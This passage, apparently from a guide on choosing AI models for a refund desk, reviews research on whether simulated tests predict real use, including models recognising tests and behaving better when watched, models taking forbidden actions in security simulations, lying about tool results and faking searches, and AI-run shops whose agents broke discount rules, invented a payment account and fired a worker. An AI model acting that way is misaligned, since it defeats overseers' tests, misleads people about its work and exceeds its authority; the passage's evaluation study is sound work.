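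Part of the agreement on the forum arises because a model that never spoke to the struggling agent could neither comfort it nor offer help. Gemini and Kimi addressed the agent in more than half of their sessions, and Grok did so in 2%. Grok had got stuck posting idle status messages, and the researchers warn against reading its scores of zero as a refusal to comfort anyone.

The contrast between software testing and purchasing is harder to dismiss because the two simulations are so similar. In both, one agent held all the resources and could rescue another agent's entire workload by sacrificing a small part of its own. But the software-testing instructions told the agent only to do what the situation called for, while the purchasing instructions told it to complete its assigned purchases and warned that any money it gave away would be gone. GPT's rate of giving fell from 95% to 3% and Kimi's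 from 98% to 4%, but Claude's fell only from 36% to 26%. The models seem to have responded very differently to having an explicit task, though the simulations differed in other ways too. Claude also ran at a very high reasoning effort in both, with no equivalent setting for the others, which may have affected its ranking.

Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect on Claude's behavior within the software-testing setting. It nearly always gave capacity away when the researchers told it that allocating capacity between the services was part of its role, but almost never did when they told it that its aim was to get further through its own service's backlog. A benchmark designer could reasonably have written either instruction, and the first would have put Claude level with the most generous models in the table.

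These results show that five models can differ by 50 points or more in one simulation of considerate behaviour and rank in a different order in the next. They don't show that empathy towards customers is equally unstable, because the recipients were other models and, in several settings, kindness competed with the agent's own work, whereas giving a customer a refund politely doesn't.

### Public and hidden tests

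Rankings can also change between two versions of the same benchmark, as they did between the public and hidden tasks of the agent-building competition in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*. For execution, the correlation between public and hidden results was slightly negative but very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is more certain and shows that the public ranking partly held on the hidden tasks, although scores averaged 11.3 points lower there. The 20 planning teams had only eight distinct public scores, so many were tied until the hidden tasks separated them.

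*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes judging a ranking by how well it predicts the ranking on tasks outside the original test. It suggests three checks. The easiest is to hold back a random part of the benchmark. A harder one is to rank systems on all kinds of task but one and see whether the order holds on the kind left out. The hardest is to reword the tasks, rename things in them and add irrelevant details.

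By the paper's criterion, the concern would be unfounded if rankings correlated at 0.85 or more in these checks. That standard is demanding for small tests, because two rankings that each had a reliability of 0.8 would correlate at only about 0.8 even if the true order never changed. A buyer who sees a lower correlation should first repeat the original test to see how closely its rankings match from one run to the next.

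### Choosing which simulations to run

The kettle shop can use the check that leaves out one kind of task at a time. It might build five simulations that differ in the ways its work does, such as the kind of request, the customer's mood and the length of the job. It should keep its own software the same in all five, since it will use that software in practice. Then it can pick the best model from four simulations, see whether that model also leads in the fifth, and repeat this with each simulation left out in turn.

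Five simulations can't settle which of two closely matched models is better. Even if neither had a lasting advantage, one of them would lead in all five about 6% of the time. Leading in three of five is almost no evidence that a model is better. The shop should look at which simulations the model lost, because losing the simulated recall matters little if it will only handle refunds.

A buyer with one narrow job may not need five simulations. The coefficient of 0.71 describes how well five simulations measure a model's average performance across many situations, but the shop's refund desk is a single situation with its own peculiarities. In the earlier example, the model that led in one unrelated simulation would also be better at a particular new job about 63% of the time, compared with about 68% for the model that led across five. One simulation could match those five if the models' situation-specific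 strengths and weaknesses in it had a correlation of only about 0.24 with those in the job. A refund simulation built from the shop's own policy, software and old tickets could plausibly reach that correlation.

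## Testing whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

Even a refund simulation built from the shop's own tickets can mislead if a model can tell that the customer isn't real. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It distorts a score if the model suspects a test more often in the simulation than in real work and behaves differently as a result. Models can differ in both respects, so the distortion may favour one candidate over another.

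### How recognising tests can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A breaks one of the shop's rules in 2% of the conversations it suspects are tests and in 10% of the others. Model B breaks the rule in 5% of conversations, whatever it suspects. If a model suspects a share *a* of its conversations, and breaks the rule at rate $v_1$ in those and $v_0$ in the rest, its overall rate is

$$V = a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,v_0$$

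Say model A suspects 80% of the benchmark's conversations but only 5% of real ones.

| | Rule-breaking in the benchmark | Rule-breaking with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6% | 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6% |
| Model B | 5% | 5% |

A scores better on the benchmark but would break the rule almost twice as often as B in the actual job. More runs wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would other simulations if A recognised those too.

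The benchmark understates A's real rate by 6 points because A suspects a test 75 percentage points more often in test conversations than in real ones, and suspicion lowers its rate by 8 points (0.75 × 8 = 6). If either difference were zero, the benchmark would be right about A. The ranking reverses only if A suspects more than 62.5% of the test conversations, since below that its measured rate rises above B's 5%.

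### Asking the model, reading its reasoning and looking inside it

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 333 of them from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. In an earlier study of nine models, which Li and colleagues built on, the top score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, as a refund agent does.

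How often a model labels transcripts as tests depends on how it is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, it labelled at most 5% of them as tests. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it labelled more than 89% as tests. The results also depend on which model wrote the real transcripts, as all the models judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Asking may itself suggest the possibility of a test, and nobody has checked whether the models answer honestly. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility during a task such as handling a refund.

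Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, so researchers can look there for mentions of being tested without asking the model a leading question. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of test runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of runs in every condition.

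A low share doesn't prove that a model is unaware. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of label to code more often when a task looked like a test. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. One model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model added them 65 points more often.

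Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside a model as it reads a prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. For every model, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7 at telling tests from real prompts. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign that it was aware of a test, and the prompts the probe rated most test-like were barely more likely to produce such a sign.

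Probes may be detecting something other than a model's recognition of a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes mostly respond to the rigid layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues built their probes from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a test, which should reduce this problem. But they tested the probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in topic and style. A shop choosing between commercial models couldn't use probes anyway, because it has no access to the models' internals.

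In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the first two methods on one model, GPT-5.2. They collected its conversations and test runs and had separate copies of the model examine them. The tests included ones for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) and reward hacking (earning marks without doing the task as intended).

| Source | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
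|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Competition maths | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The 26.8% comes mostly from one of the 15 scheming tests, in which GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44% of runs. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the others, although the copy that was asked recognised nearly every run from all 15 as a test.

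The shop's conclusion about model A would depend on the choice of measure. If A's suspicion matched the first column, A would break the rule in 2.0% of scheming-style tests and 9.6% of real conversations, so the benchmark would wrongly rank it ahead of B. If its suspicion matched the second column, it would break the rule in 7.9% of those tests, and the benchmark would correctly rank B ahead. Neither column shows which kind of recognition, if any, affects behaviour.

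### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Some experiments make a model more or less suspicious that it is being tested and record what it does. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* by adjusting the internal activity of several reasoning models. The change affected how safely the models behaved, and by different amounts in different models, so test awareness could reverse their ranking. Hobbhahn, a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, described similar results in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

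Hobbhahn also discusses an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. That resembles model A, but the same features might help a model recognise a scam, so suppressing them could worsen its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

Other results suggest a smaller effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding remarks about being tested to open-weight models' reasoning, or removing them, had little or no effect on the models' answers. But it also cites research in which similar edits changed how often models acted covertly.

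One possible reason for the disagreement is that models can suspect different kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as tests of its limits. At the kettle shop, a model that suspected a test of helpfulness might waive the $100 cap, while one that suspected a test of policy might refuse a refund the customer was owed.

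A model may also think that its surroundings are fake without thinking that it is being judged. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may behave better than usual if it thinks it is being judged, but worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake.

Researchers gave eight models simulated security tasks and counted how often each took a forbidden action against outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and three newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like a test. Models can also suspect that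 their environment is simulated. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it took the forbidden action in 32%.

A model's claim that a test is fake does not excuse its bad behaviour in that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that acted on real systems after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted the models' stated belief that nothing was real, but later said it should not have made such strong claims from their reasoning alone. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

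### Changing how realistic a test looks

More realistic tests should reduce both kinds of suspicion, but it isn't obvious what to change. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as the users' messages and the tools' responses. It does this using records of the institute's staff working with a coding agent. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. A lifelike order database may therefore not help much if the customer asks for exactly what the policy forbids, in the policy's own words. The same study found that awareness of being tested disappeared when the researchers removed instructions encouraging the model to reflect on its own thinking. This is another reason for the shop to test models under the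 instructions it will really use.

More realistic tests don't always reveal worse behaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost nothing. The agents may have been playing along with an obviously artificial scenario, but reducing the nudges would also have given them less reason to commit sabotage.

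The shop could run a better-controlled version of this experiment by writing the same $140 claim in two ways, one from "Test Customer" with order number 12345 and tidy sentences, and the other with the details and typing errors of a real ticket. Everything relevant to the refund would stay the same. Suppose model A pays the first version 2% of the time and the second 9%, while B pays both 5% of the time. The shop would then know that realistic presentation changes A's decisions but not B's, without having to decide what either model believes. Equal results would be less conclusive, because a model might recognise both versions as tests.

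### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A more thorough remedy is to use real conversations. OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation in June 2026, in the paper by Williams and colleagues and a shorter summary, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It replays the openings of real conversations through a model that the company hasn't released yet:

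1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, and use its frequency in the replies as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

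Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The team removed identifying details and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

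GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% compared with 5.4%). The two measures based on its reasoning were also similar for replayed and real conversations. This makes sense because everything before the final reply in a replayed conversation is real.

The team compared the simulation's forecasts with those from a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used, real messages that had caused trouble before. The comparison covered only prohibited content, such as harassment and extremism, and pooled three releases. Among the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. In three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong, they had produced no unsafe replies from either model, so they gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation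 was right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Forecasting how often a behaviour would occur was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
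| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and OpenAI could have used it to anticipate a threefold increase. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have given a rate too low by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the software that serves real users. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold. But for encouraging emotional dependence, the listed category closest to empathy, the simulation forecast a slight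 fall when the real rate more than doubled.

Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat a forecast of no change. It was closer in 11 of them, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. Its better results on large changes are of limited use, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the ones that do. The team had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the real results.

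Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. When the team used these chats to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so this is weak support for choosing a model.

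### What a company can borrow from it

OpenAI used the method to compare successive models of its own, whereas the shop may be choosing between models from different companies. Williams and colleagues didn't test whether the forecasts would rank those models correctly. The replayed openings also contain the old model's replies, which might suit a successor from the same company better than a rival company's model.

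The method also scores only one reply at a time. It can show whether a model offers a forbidden refund, but not whether it calms the customer over the next five messages or completes a recall. The team saw no clear benefit from simulating more turns in early trials, but the team was forecasting how often certain kinds of reply occur, not whether a long task succeeds. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the shop would have far fewer messages than that to replay.

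Tools are another difficulty, because tool calls in a replayed conversation could have real effects, such as sending money. When OpenAI replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, it used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. Another model then compared a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

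The kettle shop could take 1,000 old conversations, remove the customers' details and stop each one where the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Both candidates would then write the next reply, using a refund tool that records requests but pays nothing. If A really breaks the rule 9.6% of the time at such moments and B 5%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 points, so the shop would very probably see that B is better. The refund tool needs as much care as the conversations, because a model could recognise the test if the tool accepts any order number.

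## Comparing simulated results with results in real use

Replaying old conversations shows what each model would write next, but not whether the customer gets the right refund. Evaluators can test predictive validity directly by scoring the same models in the simulation and in the job itself, then comparing the results.

If simulated and real results rank the models in the same order, a buyer can use the simulation to pick the best one. If the gaps between the models' scores are also the right size, they can help the buyer decide whether the best model is worth a higher price. But even when the order and the gaps are right, many simulated successes could fail in real use. In the earlier example, simulated customers added 14 points to both models' scores, and model A succeeded 78% of the time with them but 64% with real customers. If the tasks were the same, A would fail with real customers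 on at least about 18% of the tasks it passed in simulation (14 / 78).

### Nine navigation models and a real robot

Robotics researchers can run this test unusually well because a room is easier to simulate than a customer's behaviour. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues compared nine navigation models, which steer a small wheeled robot to a given point using its camera. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab in three ways, scanned each arrangement in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator used for a public navigation contest that year. The models made 405 attempts in the lab and 405 on the same routes in the simulator. The lab attempts took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

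With settings close to the contest's, all but one of the models succeeded on nearly every simulated attempt, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. A second score, which gives more credit for shorter routes, had a correlation of 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in a different order in simulation than on the real robot.

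One cause was that a simulated robot that hit an obstacle slid along it, whereas the real one stopped. Some models had learned to cut corners by sliding. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score, and it reduced the number of reversed pairs to five. These are the route scores of five of the models, which differed in their cameras and in the simulator settings they trained under:

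| Model | Contest settings | Adjusted settings | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, full movement error in training | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour camera, sliding in training | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from colour, sliding in training | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera, full movement error in training | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Depth camera, half movement error in training | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

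The model that did best on the real robot also scored highest under the contest settings, but by only 0.01 over two models that did much worse on the robot. The fourth model in the table also scored higher than the fifth under these settings, although the fifth beat it by 0.15 in the lab. Across all nine models, a 0.10 lead under the contest settings corresponded to a real lead of about 0.05 on average, and a 0.10 lead under the adjusted settings corresponded to one of about 0.08.

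The adjusted figures are probably a little optimistic. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations using the real results of the same nine models, so the settings might suit a tenth model less well. The best combination included no movement error, even though real robots never move exactly as instructed. The researchers suspect that adding simulated error made the predictions worse because it didn't match the real kind. Finding a route is a simple form of planning, but none of the nine models was a language model.

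Simulation has since predicted robots' real performance on some tasks very well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between success at picking up objects in simulation and in 752 real attempts. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real attempts.

### How many models a correlation needs

A large number of real attempts makes each model's score more precise, but the certainty of the correlation also depends on how many models there are. To find the 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models, statisticians first convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly even:

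$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

They then take the values 1.96 standard errors above and below *z* and convert both back to correlations. With six models and a correlation of 0.8, *z* is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.58. The interval runs from −0.03 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be almost perfect or about zero. With 20 models and the same correlation, it would run from 0.55 to 0.92. For the adjusted success score of Kadian and colleagues' nine models, it runs from 0.41 to 0.97, but this doesn't account for how they chose the settings.

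Even a well-established correlation may not help with the choice a company actually faces. Studies tend to include weak and strong models, whereas a company usually has a few strong finalists with similar scores. If the finalists' simulated scores vary only *u* times as much as those of all models, and the relation is equally tight throughout, the correlation among them is

$$r_u = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

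If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.8 across all models, but the standard deviation of the finalists' scores is only 30% as large, the correlation among the finalists is just 0.37. The same effect may help explain why simulated users ranked agents accurately when the agents clearly differed but poorly when they were similar.

### Simulated passes that fail in a real home

A ranking also doesn't show whether a particular success would have happened in reality. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SimVerity* with ordinary smart lights in a real home. In 240 trials, the system switched a light on or off and checked the result after a set delay, sometimes only a twentieth of a second. SimuHome, a home simulator, passed all 240 trials. A camera, first tested to confirm that it could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one, recorded what the lights did.

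| What the researchers checked | Failures among the 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| Whether the system had reported the command complete | 240 |
| The state the system reported at the set moment | 20 |
| The light on camera at the set moment | 42 |
| The final state, once the light had settled | 0 |

The camera evidence showed that 17.5% of the simulated passes had failed, but none counted as failures when judged by the final state. All 42 failures came from checks made within a quarter of a second of the command, before the lights had gone out. The 17.5% therefore depends on how many very early checks the researchers included, and it isn't a general failure rate for smart homes.

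In another set of 132 trials, opening or closing a door triggered a lamp. The passes came from running the home's real control software with virtual devices. The camera recorded 38 failures (29%), but every lamp again ended in the right state.

Waiting for the lights to settle removed the failures. Reliable reporting from the devices also helped. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false reports, because the software there changed a light's recorded state only after the device had confirmed the change. The cameras at those sites couldn't judge such short delays. A second simulator didn't help, because its results matched SimuHome's whenever both produced one, and it passed lights that the camera showed were still on.

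Zhan and colleagues could also predict which passes would fail. They estimated the risk from earlier trials, based on what they were checking and whether the light was going on or off. These estimates beat a simpler forecast in all eleven later sessions. But in seven of the last eight sessions, a record of how long each device usually took did better than the estimates.

The study is about whether an action took effect. It didn't cover empathy, rule-following or planning, or compare language models, but its lesson about timing applies to refunds. Suppose the kettle shop's refund tool reports success as soon as it sends a request, and the bank rejects the payment an hour later. An agent that tells the customer the money is on its way would pass a check at the end of the conversation. The shop would find the failure only by looking at its bank records the next day.

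The risk is greater if a language model imitates the tools. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models the contents of a database, the code for a tool and a request, and asked what would change. When nothing should have changed, the models were right at least 97% of the time. But DeepSeek-V3.2 got the whole result right in only 22% of cases when one or two entries should have changed, and in 4% when seven or more should have. The scoring required an exact match, so some of these errors may be harmless. Still, a refund changes the order, the ticket and the balance, so the shop would do better to run a copy of its real database.

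### A simulated vending business and real shops

For language models, the best-known pairing of a simulation with real work comes from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes its simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, emails suppliers for stock and sets the prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. The customers never speak, because a formula calculates their purchases from the price, the day, the weather and the choice of products.

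This test mainly measures planning over a long period. It compared nine models, most of them run five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But the model's worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

The real counterpart was a fridge with a payment tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025 and lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Newer Claude models then took over, with better tools and stricter procedures. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the software and the models both changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

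Andon Labs also put machines in other companies' offices. By August 2025 it had seven, running on six language models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

Scores in the simulation have since risen a long way, though its rules have changed too. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with an average of $11,182, ahead of two competing models. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) explains that the company also came to consider real vending machines too easy and moved on to a café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco.

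Neither the Stockholm café nor the San Francisco store has done well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that the café took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000, including setup costs. In November it still wasn't making a profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's takings or more. The San Francisco store was losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

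### Failures the vending simulation anticipated and missed

The original simulation anticipated some of the ways in which real shops would go wrong:

| Failure | In the 2025 simulation | In a real shop | Source for the real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of orders | Models forgot orders or assumed they had already arrived | The café's agent forgot past orders and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff | Landymore |
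| Overreacting to a small problem | Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee | An agent described a delay in paying refunds as an apocalypse | Andon Labs |
| Giving in to customers | Customers couldn't ask for anything | An agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Andon Labs |
| Inventing things to tell customers | Customers couldn't ask questions | An agent told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Anthropic |

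The first two failures can happen in any long task, so a simulation without customers who talk could reveal them. Their causes may still differ between simulation and real use. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between failures and the point at which a model's memory filled up, but a member of Andon Labs' staff blamed limited memory for the café's repeated orders.

The other two failures can occur only when a customer can talk to the agent, and they caused much of the harm in the real shops. Andon Labs describes all its agents as eager to please, sometimes to the point of giving discounts after explicit instructions not to, which is also a failure of rule-following. A different rule-following failure occurred at the San Francisco store, where the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026)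 reported that the agent had forgotten the policy it wrote itself.

The formula also guaranteed some demand at a reasonable price, so the simulation couldn't test what an agent would do with an empty café. When Andon Labs asked the café's later agent, GPT-5.5, to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were the best because there had been no sales outside them, but the café had never opened at other times. That is poor planning, though some of the café's losses may be due to too few passers-by.

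The office customers were not typical either. Many worked for AI companies and enjoyed trying to trick the agents, usually several times a day at each machine. Andon Labs accepts that this made its tests less realistic. Journalists also enjoyed trying to trick the agent running a machine in their newsroom, and Futurism reported that the agent spent its money on items including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Customers at Anthropic's office later pressed for discounts less often, partly because they had grown tired of it. This change would have improved the results even with the same model.

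Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. These changes should make the simulation a better guide to real use, but they draw on lessons from the real shops, so a proper test needs results from new shops.

### Whether the vending simulation ranks models correctly

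Nobody has published a controlled test of whether the vending simulation's ranking holds in real use. The seven office machines had different customers, and Andon Labs didn't rank the models that ran them. The closest comparison is the café, which lost 6,000 (Petersson doesn't give the currency) in a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro and appeared to do better under GPT-5.5. The simulation had placed GPT-5.5 third, with no Gemini model above it, so the two results agree. But Gemini ran the café during the publicity around its opening, and GPT-5.5 took over when conditions had changed. Even under the same conditions, agreement on the order of two models would be weak evidence, because a random ranking would be right half the time.

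The models' mistakes with customers are more informative than their profits. Gemini granted one customer a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 was much harder to exploit, but it also refused to give an influencer something free in exchange for promotion to a claimed 17,000 followers, a trade Petersson thought might have been worth making. A single profit figure would not show this difference, just as a single τ-bench score does not show whether an agent is cautious or accommodating.

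Andon Labs has started copying its real businesses to repeat such incidents. The copy keeps the agent's full history, and a simulation takes over from there. This resembles OpenAI's deployment simulation, but the agent can continue for many steps. The team first used this method after a radio station run by Gemini played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. In 25 repeats per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never.

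The difference between Grok and the last two is far too large to be due to chance. It is unknown whether the percentages match real use, because the request came up there only once, with one model. A model with a count of zero might still play the song sometimes, since one that played it 11% of the time would have about a 5% chance of refusing in all 25 repeats.

### Expert ratings and pupils' learning

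A simulation can agree with expert opinion and still fail to predict the result the buyer cares about. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, show how this can happen in education. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of real maths lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds in the United States. They compared these ratings with trained observers' ratings and with how much the teachers' pupils learned over the year, adjusted for earlier results and other differences between the pupils.

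The models agreed more with one another than with the observers. Models whose ratings were closer to the observers' were not correspondingly better at identifying the teachers whose pupils learned most, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to learning. Choosing a different model or prompt would not have helped much, because these choices reliably accounted for only 15% of the error.

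Hardy and Kim also tried combining the models, first by giving more weight to those that did well on tests of teaching knowledge and, separately, by counting only the lessons on which several models agreed. Both methods often worsened the match with pupils' learning. If the models make the same errors in judging teaching, their agreement may simply reflect those errors.

Learning gains are a noisy measure of a single lesson because they describe a teacher's whole year, while each transcript covers only part of one lesson. The observers had also watched videos that the models couldn't see. The models rated teaching but didn't teach, so the study can't show whether a model with a high teaching score would help pupils. It compares several models on how well they judge lessons, but doesn't test empathy, rule-following or planning.

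Its result still matters for empathy scores from model judges, because Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between experts and the people seeking support.

### Using live trials to test a simulation

None of these studies scored several models for empathy or rule-following in a simulation and then compared the same models with real customers under matched conditions. For planning, Vending-Bench provides only simulated results. The Oxford medical study tested chatbots with people, but mainly compared using a chatbot with not using one, and OpenAI's deployment simulation forecast real behaviour only for one company's successive models. A high correlation between simulated and real results for robots that pick up objects doesn't show that simulated customers are realistic, because people, unlike objects, can change their behaviour in response to politeness.

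A company with enough customers can collect the missing evidence itself. The kettle shop could assign incoming conversations at random to its current model or a new one, with staff approving each refund. A week later, it would check how many of each model's customers had received what the policy entitled them to, and compare the gap between the models with the gap in its simulation.

One live trial is weak evidence of whether the simulation is useful, because even a useless simulation would pick the better of two models half the time. The shop would have to record whether the simulation and the live trial agreed each time it considered a new model. A useless simulation would agree with at least seven of eight live trials only 3.5% of the time, and with at least six of eight 14% of the time.

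The live trials need to be large, because chance results in small trials can make an accurate simulation look inaccurate. Suppose success rates are around 70% and the true gap between the models is 4 percentage points in every trial. With 200 customers per model, the worse model would come out ahead in about 19% of trials, so even a simulation that always picked the better model would have only a 53% chance of agreeing with at least seven of eight trials. With 1,000 customers per model, that chance rises to 98%.

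The shop should also occasionally try a model that did badly in the simulation, perhaps by having it write drafts that staff rewrite before sending. Otherwise, the shop will never find out which good models it has been rejecting.

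## Choosing a model: a worked example

Suppose the kettle shop's staff still answer every refund request, about 30,000 a year, and the shop wants a language model to take over. It has ten models to choose from. The shop's numbers are invented, but a real shop could follow the same steps.

### Minimum standards and qualities to maximise

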